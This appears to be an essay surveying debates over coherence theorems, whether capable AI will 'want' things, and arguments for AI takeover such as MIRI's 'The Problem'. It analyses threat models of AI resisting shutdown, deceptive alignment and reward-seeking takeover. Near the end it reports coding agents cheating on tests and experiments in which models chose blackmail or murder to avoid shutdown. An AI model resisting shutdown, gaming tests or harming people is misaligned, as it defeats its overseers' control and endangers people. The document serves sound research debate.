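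A commenter found a problem with the policy when chance is involved. Suppose you turn down $50 for a lottery ticket that will probably pay $100, and the ticket loses. Someone then offers you $49. Under the policy, you must refuse because you earlier turned down $50, which you prefer to $49, so you end up with nothing. Thornley accepted the point and restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

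Another difficulty is that an agent can pass up gains. John Wentworth suggested that agents with gaps should trade only for something they strictly prefer. Suppose you have the egg without the dollar, and the dealer will swap it for the album and then the album for the egg with the dollar. On Wentworth's rule, you refuse the first swap and miss the dollar. Thornley makes this objection, but his own policy, read literally, allows the same mistake, since you have not yet turned down anything better when you refuse the first swap.

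An agent that knows all the offers in advance can avoid both mistakes by choosing a final outcome before it starts. It picks a reachable outcome to which it prefers no other, then makes the trades that lead there. Trades never add to the outcomes it can reach, so it will never meet an option it prefers to the one it chose. So, as Thornley concluded, an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid dominated strategies, at least when it knows the trades in advance and they involve no chance.

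Avoiding dominated strategies is a modest achievement, though. One commenter imagined an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Given a plain choice between A and C, it sometimes takes C. Now suppose that after taking C, it could pay a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A. The agent foresees that choosing C would leave it with A but two pennies poorer, so it takes A at once and would even pay a penny to do so, which means paying to avoid extra options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that the agent never settles for something worse than another available option. He also said he had become less sure that real AI systems would know in advance which trades were coming.

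### Gustafsson's objection

Gustafsson argues that gaps are irrational even though the simple money pump doesn't force anyone to make both swaps. He relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Once you have the album, you can no longer get A. The dealer is offering A−, and you don't prefer the album to it, so the swap can't be irrational. But making both swaps is irrational, because you lose a dollar for nothing. Gustafsson thinks that an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice, so the mistake must have been the first swap. He concludes that it is irrational to give up A for a choice between B and A−, and he uses this rule to build another pump, in which an agent with gaps has no acceptable course of action.

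Thornley's policy violates separability, since it requires you to refuse A− because of an option you turned down earlier. In an exchange about the post, Gustafsson objected that you have no reason at that point to rule out A−, because nothing still available is better. He added that the danger of money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, since complete preferences would avoid them too.

Thornley answered that he and Gustafsson were asking different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction. That prediction requires separability to describe how advanced agents are disposed to choose, and it fails if even one of them lets past options affect its choices. Thornley thinks most humans do this, and an AI might remember its past choices better than humans do.

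This seems right. Even if Gustafsson has described rationality correctly, a system that follows the policy loses no money, so the threat of losing money gives it no reason to change. The coherence argument requires advanced agents to obey separability, so Thornley has to show only that some might not. Someone could still predict that advanced agents will be rational in Gustafsson's sense, but they would need a reason other than the threat of losing money.

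A related objection is that the policy gradually makes the agent's preferences complete. Once the agent has turned down the egg with the dollar, it will always refuse the egg alone, and an observer might conclude that it prefers the album. Thornley accepts that an agent that has turned down enough options will behave as if it had no gaps in its preferences, but that might take a very long time or never happen. After one refusal, the agent could still have no preference between the album and the egg with the dollar.

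### The argument about the title

Many comments on *There are no coherence theorems* were about its title. One critic called it "just straightforwardly wrong" because the theorems exist and have something to do with coherence. He compared it to a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems". The most famous such theorem, Arrow's, proves that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One could define a voting impossibility theorem as one that proves every voting system violates at least one of these conditions, point out that Arrow's assumptions don't cover every system, and accuse everyone who has used the phrase of making an error. The critic thought people who work on voting would be justifiably annoyed.

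Someone replied that such a post would have a point, because Arrow's theorem does not apply to approval voting, in which people tick every candidate they find acceptable. If a campaigner claimed that the theorem made seriously flawed elections inevitable, it would be reasonable to ask whether approval voting escapes the problem. The critic had chosen the example partly because the voting theorems have such gaps, and said he would welcome a post that explained them. He disliked the announcement that the theorems did not exist.

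Another critic tried to refute the title by producing a coherence theorem. He started from the complete class theorem and added two money pumps to supply the conditions it assumes. The first was the circle of paid swaps from the fruit example, which he took to show that an agent's preferences must be transitive. The second was for agents that have no preference between some pairs of goods. The critic would swap such goods in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and he did not expect the agent to object.

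Thornley replied that the first pump rules out only circular preferences. Transitivity requires more, because an agent could prefer A to B and B to C and still have a gap between A and C. Against the second pump, he cited his policy, which leads an agent to turn down the swap that would complete the pump, even though it has no preference between the two goods on offer. The "completed" theorem therefore includes an assumption about how agents with gaps behave, which Thornley disputes.

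The critic answered that a rock cannot pursue a dominated strategy either, because it has no preferences. He wanted to see a powerful agent that steers the future and wastes nothing but does not look like an expected utility maximizer. Thornley said the rock was a poor comparison, because one can represent it as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. He then described an agent "as powerful and future-steering as you like" with a gap in its preferences like the one in the money pump. This shows that such an agent is consistent, but not that anybody would end up building one. It also only partly answers the critic, who had asked for specific behaviour rather than a description of preferences.

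Much of this dispute was verbal. One critic uses "coherence theorem" for any result showing that an agent who follows certain principles will have a certain property, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem clearly fits that definition. Thornley uses it for a theorem that would make his first premise true. He told his critics to use the label however they liked, because the premise is still false without the word "coherence". The theorems that meet the broad definition don't support the conclusion, and no theorem meets the narrow definition, which would support it. As with "orthogonality", the substitution test shows that no single meaning of the term makes the argument work.

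The title could mislead someone who read no further, but the post gives the narrow definition in its second sentence, so Thornley did not retreat to it when people complained. His critics have a better case when they ask how many of the people he quotes made the mistake. One argued that an English summary of a theorem always leaves out some assumptions, and that it is unreasonable to treat every omission as an error. That is a fair defence of someone who would have named completeness if asked, but a weaker one of someone who omitted it and then treated the conclusion as proved, because completeness is the assumption that needed defending.

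The first critic also said that hardly anyone believes the theorems prove every advanced AI will be a perfect expected utility maximizer, since an AI could be consistent about everything except one trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley replied that he was attacking the weaker claim that any agent not representable as a maximizer will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. He thinks this is false too, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid dominated strategies in every situation, including those that never arise.

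### What remains in dispute

The remaining question is whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. The critic who made the voting comparison found completeness "quite reasonable", and later agreed that arguing against it was worthwhile. Another commenter expected a sophisticated system to think harder about the egg and the album until it knew which it valued more, at least when the stakes were high. Others gave reasons to expect gaps in a system's preferences. Working out a preference between every pair of options may take more effort than it is worth. A system that learns its values from humans may also learn their gaps. If developers train a system to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, it will always take that default there, whatever the alternatives are.

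A commenter suggested a weaker theorem, which Thornley thought roughly matched one already in the literature. An agent with gaps may be representable by several utility functions together, so that it prefers one option to another only if all of them agree. Suppose one function cares mostly about money and the other mostly about family history:

| Option | First utility function | Second utility function |
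|---|---|---|
| A (egg and dollar) | 10 | 3 |
| A− (egg only) | 9 | 2 |
| B (album) | 4 | 8 |

Both functions rank A above A−, but they disagree about the album, so the agent has a gap between the album and either version of the egg. Such an agent resembles a committee whose members can each veto a change. It may still be powerful, and dangerous if every member wants something harmful, so showing that an AI has incomplete preferences does not show that it is safe.

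A commenter suggested to Thornley that anyone who tries to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding such agents very well, will probably get something close to an expected utility maximizer. Thornley conceded that this "could well be right", which narrows the disagreement further. He mainly opposed the idea that an agent built *not* to maximize expected utility will later turn itself into an expected utility maximizer to escape money pumps. If that idea is correct, giving AI systems incomplete preferences to make them easier to shut down would be an unstable design.

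### From coherence to dangerous goals

Even if Thornley is wrong and all advanced AI systems will be representable as expected utility maximizers, it does not follow that they will pursue goals in a worrying way. Rohin Shah made this argument in a 2018 essay. A robot that lies on the ground and twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history. A similar function can be constructed for any behaviour, so being representable as an expected utility maximizer does not rule out any behaviour.

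*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but thinks it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) makes a similar objection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, pointing out that Shah's argument is about logical implication, whereas anyone predicting AI behaviour cares about probabilities. Coherence might make some kinds of behaviour much more likely without making any impossible.

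Grace's other reply is that an agent can look coherent from outside without being coherent inside. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later saves $1 by accepting a deal that restricts the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership provided. An observer could find a utility function that fits these choices, such as one that values agreeing to things. But if the program really wants its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, it is wasting money that it would rather save, which gives it a reason to change.

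She compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees. An AI might resolve its own conflicts, its makers might resolve them to improve the product, or more coherent systems might outcompete less coherent ones.

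Grace then argues that the change will usually make a system more goal-directed. If a program treats a red ball as worth anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to value some exact sequence of trades. It ends up with much the same goals as before and pursues them with less waste. She offers this as a guess. She says nobody knows how strong the force is, and it has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. It may not apply at all to a system that has nothing like preferences.

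### Shah and Ngo reply

Shah answered in the comments on Grace's essay that she had mistaken his target. He thought her argument worked if you assumed that an AI cares about fairly simple things, but that this assumption already included goal-directedness. He had meant to attack an argument he used to hear often: a superintelligent agent will follow the principles of rationality, so one can model it as an expected utility maximizer, so it will seek power and kill everyone. That argument was meant to derive goals from intelligence alone. Shah thought that an advanced AI probably would care about things, but that this depended on how people built it. He doubted, for example, that anyone could accurately describe GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as caring about things.

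Grace proposed separating two steps. A system *weakly* has goals if it is at least sometimes driven toward something, and it *strongly* has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. The force she describes is supposed to move a system from weak goals to strong ones, while Shah's objection concerns how an intelligent system comes to have weak goals at all. Shah agreed that this was basically right, that the force probably does not exist for systems with no goals, and that its strength in other systems is unclear.

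They had agreed on more than their titles suggest. Rob Bensinger suggested that Shah replace "imply" with "entail", because Shah had meant "imply" in the logical sense, while in everyday speech it often means "make more likely". By the time Thornley cited Shah's essay, its title was *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, so both titles can be true.

Richard Ngo raised a more fundamental objection. He said he didn't reject Grace's claim that anything with weak goals has reason to become an expected utility maximizer, but he didn't know what it meant for a real system. Her claim depends on the system having internal preferences that are separate from its behaviour. But her test for whether something counts as a preference is whether it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes. If preferences are defined by behaviour after all, Shah's twitching robot is a problem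 for her argument again.

Ngo compared expected utility to the health points that keep a character alive in a video game. Health points obviously have something to do with health, and one could prove theorems about them, such as that having more is always better, but nobody knows what a real person's health points are. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that theorems that showed doctors how to use such points to decide which patients to treat first would be a great advance, even without a full definition of damage. Ngo agreed that the points might help with that decision, but said they would be useless for designing an artificial liver, which requires understanding cells and tissues. He thinks people who use utilities to reason about designing advanced AI are making a similar mistake.

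Thornley's argument also limits where Grace's force applies. The gym program wastes money because it weighs the same things inconsistently. An agent with gaps that follows Thornley's policy wastes nothing, so it has no such reason to close them. Grace's opening account of coherence arguments includes the premise he denies, that agents who don't maximize expected utility will do worse by their own lights, "at least in some situations, though they may not arise". If he is right, that premise is false for agents with gaps, but her reasoning about systems that do waste resources is unaffected.

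### Is "pressure" a retreat from "theorem"?

The claim that a force makes coherent behaviour more likely is much weaker than a theorem that it is inevitable. Grace's essay is not a motte-and-bailey, with the theorem as the bailey and the force as the motte, though a critic might see it as one. Her title includes the word "force", she does not claim to believe the older argument that she reconstructs, and she says near the end that an incentive for something does not mean it will happen. When Shah corrected her reading of him, she restated the argument with his missing step as a separate premise. She never goes back to claiming that coherence proves advanced AI will have dangerous goals.

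The charge of equivocation would fit a writer who told the public that mathematics shows advanced AI must maximize expected utility, retreated to talking about incentives when someone mentioned completeness, and later cited the theorems for the original claim again. Thornley's quotations show several writers taking the first of these steps but not the other two, and he accuses people of making an error, not of using a trick. Such an error can last a long time without anyone retreating if most readers never look up the theorem.

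### Another meaning of "incoherence"

Researchers have also tried to measure how coherent AI systems are, and here the word changes its meaning again. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research fellowship, gave AI models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

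incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A system that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is correct, so its incoherence is 1.

On the paper's tasks, which included science questions and programming problems, the longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became. The effect of size varied, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A post on LessWrong objected that they had overstated their case.

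Coherence theorems concern a different kind of incoherence. Someone with circular preferences who makes the same three fruit swaps every time, and loses money every time, scores 0 for incoherence on this measure because her errors are all bias. An expected utility maximizer that doesn't care how it does on a test might answer at random, and most of its error could then be variance. The measure is more relevant to Grace's distinction between weak and strong goals, because a system whose actions vary unpredictably is not pursuing outcomes consistently. But a system might score high only because the task is hard for it, or low because it makes the same harmless mistake every time.

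## Defending one premise at a time

When Shah found a gap in Grace's argument about coherence, Grace added the missing step as a separate premise. Many writers on AI risk separate their premises from the start. They defend one claim, ask the audience to grant it for now, and move on to the next. Anyone who arrives in the middle hears a person known for an alarming claim defending a modest one, which can sound the same as a retreat to the motte.

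### What an argument in stages needs

Suppose an engineer believes that a river will flood a town in May. Her reasons are that the snow in the mountains is unusually deep, that it will melt quickly, and that the levee is too low. Somebody at a meeting doubts that the snow is deep, so she spends an hour on snow measurements. She has not retreated from her claim about the flood, provided that:

1. She has said that the flood also depends on the melt and the levee.
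2. She has separate evidence for each of these. A snow gauge cannot measure a levee.
3. She does not treat her confidence about the snow as confidence about the flood. The gauges might make the depth of the snow practically certain and leave the flood a coin toss.

She may announce her conclusion at the beginning, which helps the audience see how much she still has to argue. She must not act as if the sceptic conceded the flood by conceding the snow. She also has to address the levee eventually, though not necessarily at the same meeting. If she has answered every question about the levee for ten years by going back to the snow, people can reasonably doubt that she has anything to say about the levee.

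Definitions also affect what someone concedes by granting a premise. If "deep" means "deep enough to flood the town", nobody can grant that the snow is deep without granting the flood. If it means "deeper than last year", the sceptic can grant the premise without conceding the flood, but the engineer can't later rely on the stronger meaning.

### Soares on wanting

Nate Soares of MIRI had this problem with the word "want" in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). People had noticed that language models did not seem to want much, and asked when writers who had predicted goal-driven agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with lots of foreshadowing, and that he thought the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact".

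He uses "wants" in what he calls the behaviorist sense. An AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

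Under that definition, his first claim is almost a tautology, as he says himself. Much of the work in a long project is dealing with things nobody planned for, and a system that switched to a new target after every setback would never finish. The claim isn't entirely a tautology, because a system might succeed by following a fixed plan that happened to work. In an earlier comment, which a reader quoted in the discussion, Soares explained why he doubts this for hard tasks. A biologist's next experiment depends on the results of the last one, and a plan that covered every possible result would be impossibly large, just as even a chess program can't list all its moves before the game starts.

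Soares then claims separately, with what he calls "even less argument", that an AI that is good at long tasks need not want what its developers trained it to pursue. He compares this to human evolution. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that humans wanted as many descendants as possible, but humans later invented birth control. Finally, he infers that an AI that has the wrong target and is very good at getting past obstacles will treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

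| Claim | Soares's support | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A system that can do long tasks wants things | Nearly follows from the definition | Whether the model itself does the wanting, or only the model together with its prompt |
| It will want something its developers did not intend | The comparison with evolution | How large the difference will be, and whether training gives people more control than evolution had |
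| It will resist shutdown | Shutdown is an obstacle like any other | Whether persistence against ordinary obstacles extends to people's orders |

Soares keeps the first two claims separate and admits he offers little support for the second. The inference about shutdown is the weak point, and the substitution test shows why. If "many kinds of obstacles" includes people trying to stop the system, then anything that wants an outcome resists shutdown by definition, but long tasks no longer require wanting. An AI can design a bridge without being able to stop a client from cancelling the project. If the phrase covers only ordinary obstacles, such as missing data and late deliveries, then long tasks do require wanting, but it doesn't follow that the system will resist shutdown.

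The argument depends on a bridge premise that a system that learns to get around ordinary obstacles will also get around human intervention. This may well be true. A system rewarded in training for getting past everything in its way might not make an exception for its owners, and nobody knows how to guarantee that it would. But the premise is a prediction about how training generalizes, and the near-tautology Soares started with does not support it.

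### Christiano's objection

In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that Soares's kind of wanting was not the kind that arguments for AI risk depend on. A language model that gives good advice on how to achieve X will give equally good advice on Y if asked about Y instead. If someone connects the model to tools and tells it to achieve X, it will look for ways around obstacles. By Soares's definition it now wants X, yet the user can change what it wants by typing a different prompt.

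Christiano pointed out that the arguments for AI risk rely on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. He saw a sleight of hand in first saying that an AI that completes a long task by definition wanted to complete it, and then saying that an AI that wants something will undermine safety measures. He called this a "semantic motte and bailey".

He didn't deny that more powerful systems are more likely to want things. But he expected a system that earns high reward in many different situations to want reward, or something that had always gone along with reward in training. He thought this was much closer to a tautology than Soares's claim, and that it had no special connection to long tasks.

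Another objection in the discussion was that an AI might achieve long-term results without wanting them. Suppose developers want a system to work toward an objective six months away. They could show people an hour of its work at a time and train it on the ratings those people give for how promising that hour looks. The system might learn to do whatever the raters approve of without caring about the result in six months. Similarly, a manager with long-term plans can get useful work from an employee who never thinks beyond the current week. The objector accepted that such a system might perform worse than one trained on final results, but thought it unclear how much worse.

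### "One thing at a time"

One of the post's defenders accepted much of this. The defender wrote that it would be "super safe" if people could see what an AI wanted and set it with a prompt, but that the AI would still want things. The defender proposed taking "one thing at a time", first establishing that the ability to do long tasks goes with wanting, then arguing about whether people will be able to see and control what future systems want. The defender doubted that people would be able to if developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its results. Much of the defender's hope for a technical solution lay in keeping an AI's reasoning visible to humans.

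This reply meets the conditions for arguing in stages. The defender names the missing step, treats it as an open question with its own evidence, and admits that the conclusion fails if people keep control. The defender also gives a good reason not to include loss of control in the definition of "want", which would be like defining deep snow as snow that floods the town.

But a commenter defending somebody else's post can't add a step to its argument. One critic said that if this was all Soares had meant, he might as well have shown people AI agents that already pursue goals and warned that more competent ones would be scary if their goals conflicted with ours. The defender answered that this was almost exactly their own usual pitch, and that they weren't there to defend Soares's decision to write a different one. By then the two largely agreed about AI agents but disagreed about what Soares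 was trying to say.

Christiano's accusation combines two charges, equivocation and a pattern of retreat and return. To establish the pattern, he would need to show that Soares gave up the claim about shutdown under pressure and later went back to it, but Soares makes that claim openly in the same post as the near-tautology. Someone else fell back on the modest claim, and that person didn't go on to assert the strong one. The charge of equivocation is stronger, because the post uses one idea of an obstacle to connect long tasks with wanting and a wider one to connect wanting with shutdown.

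Steven Byrnes was also critical when he reviewed the post for LessWrong's selection of the best writing of 2023. He agreed that nothing in it proves we are doomed, and didn't think Soares had explicitly claimed that it did. But he thought it "gives a vibe of being an argument for doom" beyond the familiar points about shutdown and wrong goals, and that this had confused the commenters. Byrnes listed several ways to avoid doom that the post ignores. An AI might want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and the second desire might be strong enough to win whenever they conflict. Developers might design its motivation so that betrayal never looks attractive. Or people might decide not to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own.

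Byrnes voted strongly against including the post, though he thought its main insight was important. The fact that language models don't pursue long-term goals can relieve someone worried about AI and disappoint an investor. Companies are working to change that fact, and the more they succeed, the less reason the worried person has for relief.

It is hard to hold writers responsible for the impression a text gives, because they can always point to its literal wording. But Soares could have prevented much of the confusion by adding a paragraph that listed what he had not argued.

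### Arguments about a defined class

The people Soares was answering had treated the mildness of current models as evidence against the case for AI risk. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter rejected this kind of evidence altogether. The commenter wrote that the case for doom is about generally intelligent systems that can reshape the world on their own as humans do, only more powerfully, and was never about "AI systems" in general. Nobody, the commenter pointed out, thinks a hand-written bot for a shooting game will end the world. If current models are harmless, that is "just evidence that they're not AGI yet".

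It is reasonable to limit an argument in this way. The flood engineer's claim is about rivers fed by mountain snow, so a dry river in the desert does not refute it. But with that limit, she also needs the premise that the town's river is fed by mountain snow. The corresponding bridge premise about AI is that developers will build systems in the dangerous class. The commenter supplied it by saying that AI companies are deliberately trying to build general, autonomous systems and regard today's less capable models as steps towards them. MIRI's *The Problem*, a public statement of the case for halting the development of superintelligence, supports the same premise on the grounds that goal-oriented behaviour is economically useful and the leading companies are explicitly trying to produce it.

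Limiting a claim to one class of systems shields it from counterexamples if people decide whether a system belongs to the class by checking whether it is dangerous. Abram Demski, commenting on Soares's post, complained that people who worry about AI risk tend to use "AGI" to mean any AI that would wipe out humanity if its goals were wrong. He thought GPT-4, a language model from 2023, already qualified as AGI because it was at least as good as a random person at most tasks that can be done in text. Someone replied that the important threshold was the ability to keep making technological progress without human help. Either standard would avoid the problem, because observers can apply it before they know whether the system is safe.

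The commenter does not quite keep to this rule in the remark about current models. The game bot is outside the class because it can do nothing except play its game. But concluding that a model is outside the class *because it is harmless* assumes that every member is dangerous, which is the claim under dispute. Häggström did something similar when he told the biologist that if a paperclip maximizer changed its mind, it had never really been one.

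The commenter said that a good objection would be an argument that a general, world-shaping system could exist without being the kind of system the case for doom is about. The commenter had not seen such an argument and, citing coherence theorems, thought it might be possible to prove that none exists. But those theorems allow for capable agents that are not expected utility maximizers, so they do not prove that the two kinds of system are the same.

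The choice of definition also affects which premise is hard to defend. If the class is systems that can run a company or design a drug, there is plenty of evidence that developers want to build them, but someone has to show that they would be dangerous. If the class is systems that pursue a fixed goal against human opposition, the danger is obvious, but no company is trying to build one, so a defender has to explain how one would be built by accident. An argument equivocates if it uses the first definition to show that people will build such systems and the second to show that they would be dangerous. Müller and Cannon suspected this kind of equivocation in the word "intelligence".

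One reader of Soares's post tried to get a testable prediction out of the dispute. The reader was 70% confident that by December 2025, AI could write novels that judges in a blind comparison would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. If so, the reader was 85% confident that systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Somebody answered that the meaning of "tool-like" was almost the entire disagreement, and that defining it precisely would take substantial scientific progress. The reader suggested letting a poll of AI researchers decide, and asked what Soares had looked at when he judged that GPT did not want things. That is a good question for anyone who says a system isn't yet in the dangerous class, because they must be using some standard, even a rough one, and can write it down before the next system arrives.

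### The diagnostic dilution charge

MIRI concludes near the top of *The Problem* that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. It then argues in four stages that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way, that its goals are very likely to be wrong, and that a superintelligence with wrong goals would be lethal. The second stage closely follows Soares. MIRI calls solving problems over a long time horizon "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour. By goal-oriented behaviour it means only that an AI "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome".

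*MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution* objects to how this stage connects to the rest, and introduces the objection with a joke. You are about to meet someone and wonder how many children they have. The number is a nonnegative 32-bit integer, one of the whole numbers a computer can store in 32 bits. More than 99.9% of those integers are above a million, so this person very probably has more than a million children.

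Let *X* be what you know, *Y* something vaguer that follows from it, and *A* the outcome you want to predict. You need P(*A* | *X*), the probability of *A* given everything you know. Diagnostic dilution means using P(*A* | *Y*) instead, which throws away information. Here *X* is "this is a number of children", *Y* is "this is a 32-bit integer" and *A* is "it is above a million".

The critic finds the same mistake in MIRI's case, using an admitted caricature. An AI that builds football stadiums on its own has to cope with unreliable suppliers, negotiate planning permission, and spend its money on the stadium rather than on an amazing statue outside, so it shows plenty of goal-directed behaviour. According to instrumental convergence, systems that pursue goals often try to eliminate agents that threaten them, so the stadium builder probably will too. But nothing in the imagined work required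 the AI to eliminate anyone. The prediction that it would try comes from thinking about goal-directed agents in general rather than about building stadiums.

The critic suggests two repairs. One is to imagine AI systems that must work under attack, perhaps in a war, and so must learn to remove threats. The critic takes this worry seriously, but notes that a system can fight off hackers and still obey its legitimate operators. The other is to add a bridge premise that a sufficiently smart system with some signs of goal-directedness will pick up the remaining traits of goal-directed agents as it generalizes from its training. The critic says MIRI should state this premise explicitly if it believes it.

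The critic also doubts that premise. Developers could assemble the stadium builder from AI lawyers, AI builders and other systems that had each succeeded on smaller projects, or train it in a detailed simulation of a city. In both cases, people would have seen most of the behaviour it needed before it started work, so little of that behaviour would need to be explained by a general tendency toward agency.

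Several readers thought the example was too easy because humans already know how to build stadiums and can check the result. They argued that for a task such as eliminating all diseases, nobody could test each component in advance or build a good enough simulation, so developers would have to let AI systems design other AI systems or learn in the real world. The critic replied that curing diseases still consists of science, negotiation and office politics, and does not include eliminating threatening agents.

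Another reader complained that the critic had left out MIRI's argument that developers will give AI the wrong goals. For example, an AI that wanted to build stadiums, legally or not, might threaten the mayor. One that wanted to maximize a stadium's income forever might take over the economy and make tickets the standard currency. The critic answered that the example assumes only that the AI builds stadiums, not that it has a goal of building them, and that it is too early to worry about getting a single overriding goal exactly right until someone has shown that a useful system must have one.

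The most precise reply was a piece of algebra. If everything that is *X* is also *Y*, then

P(*X* | *Y*) ≤ P(not *A* | *Y*) / P(not *A* | *X*).

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 goal-directed systems are dangerous and 10 are harmless. If all systems that do long tasks are goal-directed and half of them are harmless, there can be at most 20 of them, because the harmless half must be among those 10. So anyone who thinks that goal-directed systems are nearly always dangerous, but that systems that do long tasks often aren't, must also think that systems that do long tasks are a rare kind of goal-directed system. The reader found that hard to believe, because they look like the standard example of a goal-directed system.

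The critic did find it believable. The claim that goal-directed agents are usually dangerous comes from considering all possible agents, almost none of which would build stadiums or do anything else on a list of useful tasks. The reader had meant long tasks of every kind, not a particular list. The algebra shows what each side has to believe, but the answer depends on which systems we count. Thorstad raised the same difficulty in objecting to shuffling rewards, arguing that the relevant agents are the ones developers are likely to produce, not all possible ones.

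The critic is right that a premise is missing. Before its section on wrong goals, while still explaining goal-oriented behaviour, MIRI writes that the mechanism that makes an AI useful "will also make the AI want to prevent humans from interfering in its work". Its example of such behaviour is the chess program Stockfish, which never gives up trying to win and changes its plans as soon as an opponent blocks them. Yet anyone can close Stockfish in the middle of a game. MIRI could answer that Stockfish knows nothing about computers or people, whereas a superintelligence would know about both. In that case the resistance comes from goal-oriented behaviour combined with broad knowledge and a goal that still matters to the system when its owner wants it to stop. MIRI would need a separate argument that the goal would still matter then.

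MIRI states its conclusion about extinction at the beginning, though, and never suggests that goal-oriented behaviour alone would prove it, so it is not hiding a strong claim behind a weak one. It also gives separate reasons to expect wrong goals, including that developers train systems whose inner workings they don't understand, and that training changes how a system behaves without reliably giving it the intended goal. The passage on chess is only part of MIRI's case, so critics should not treat it as the whole, and readers can find it convincing without accepting the rest.

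### A goal for each task or one goal for all of them

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* identifies another gap between ordinary goal-directedness and the kind that some takeover stories need. Its example of the ordinary kind is a laboratory rat that has learned to take three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. If the experimenter moves the rat back, it takes six steps, so we predict its behaviour better by assuming that it is heading for the lever than by assuming that it will take three steps. According to the essay, AI systems are likely to have goals in this sense because users want systems that can adapt when something goes wrong.

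The two takeover stories, however, depend on what the essay calls "Consequentialist Planning", with a goal that outlasts any single task. In the story about deceptive alignment, an AI behaves well in training to help it achieve a hidden goal later. In the story about reward maximization, an AI comes to value reward for its own sake and seizes control to get more of it. An AI that cared only about reward in the current episode would do just as well in training and would have no obvious reason to take over afterwards. So, according to the essay, defenders of these stories should argue separately that the AI would have a lasting goal.

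It accuses two researchers, Gillen and Barnett, of supporting only the first of these claims when the takeover stories need the second:

- In every task, there is some outcome that the system pursues.
- There is some outcome that the system pursues in every task.

The two sentences are easy to confuse because they use the same words, but the second is much stronger. For example, everybody has a mother, but no single person is the mother of everyone. Similarly, an assistant that arranges a meeting on Monday and investigates a scientific question on Tuesday pursues an outcome each day without having a goal that connects them.

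A commenter on the essay pointed out that goals that change with the task are not necessarily safe. A typo in a prompt might turn one copy of a system into a paperclip maximizer, which could break into other computers and start more copies with the same faulty prompt. A system whose goal covers only the current episode might find a way to prolong the episode indefinitely. A single task can also be dangerous if it has no natural end, such as maximizing a stadium's income forever. The essay's author accepted that other risks remain if Consequentialist Planning is false. The two stories fail without that premise, but a defender can tell a different story with its own premises.

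### What capable agents can tell us

In 2023 Soares could explain the mildness of language models by pointing out that they were bad at long tasks. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They keep working toward a result when a test fails or a tool breaks, so by his definition they want things much more than the models of 2023 did. His first claim has held up, but his definition of "want" made that almost certain. An agent that finishes the job its user gave it is pursuing the user's goal, as the user hoped.

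*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposes that traits such as persistence and adaptability underlie success at long tasks, and describes simple automated tests for them. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real problems in software projects. Three other simple tests had correlations above 0.8. These preliminary results fit Soares's view that long tasks need the ability to adapt, though better models may just do better on all such tests. The results don't show what a model would do if its user told it to stop.

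The stadium critic's extensive use of coding systems in 2025 gives more direct evidence about whose goals such systems pursue. The systems worked hard to make their code pass its tests. When the code was too difficult, they sometimes cheated on the tests or wrote programs that kept running despite errors. This gives some support to Soares's claim that a system's target can differ from the intended one, since users want working code and not just a pass. But a system that cared about passing above all else could also have persuaded users to ask for something easier, quietly changed the specification, or talked them out of strict testing. The critic never saw the systems do any of that. One person's experience with older systems can't settle the matter, but it shows that a system can pursue the wrong target without trying to change what it is asked to do or how it is tested.

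The critic also discusses Anthropic experiments in which models had to choose between blackmailing or killing someone and being shut off without achieving their goal. They chose blackmail or murder fairly often. The critic counts this as evidence that goal-directedness generalizes, partly because the behaviour seemed more common in models that could handle longer tasks. But the evidence is weak because, by the critic's account, the models were instructed to focus on achieving their goal above all else. A model that obeys such an instruction is dangerous, but much of the single-mindedness that the experiment was meant to find came from the instruction.

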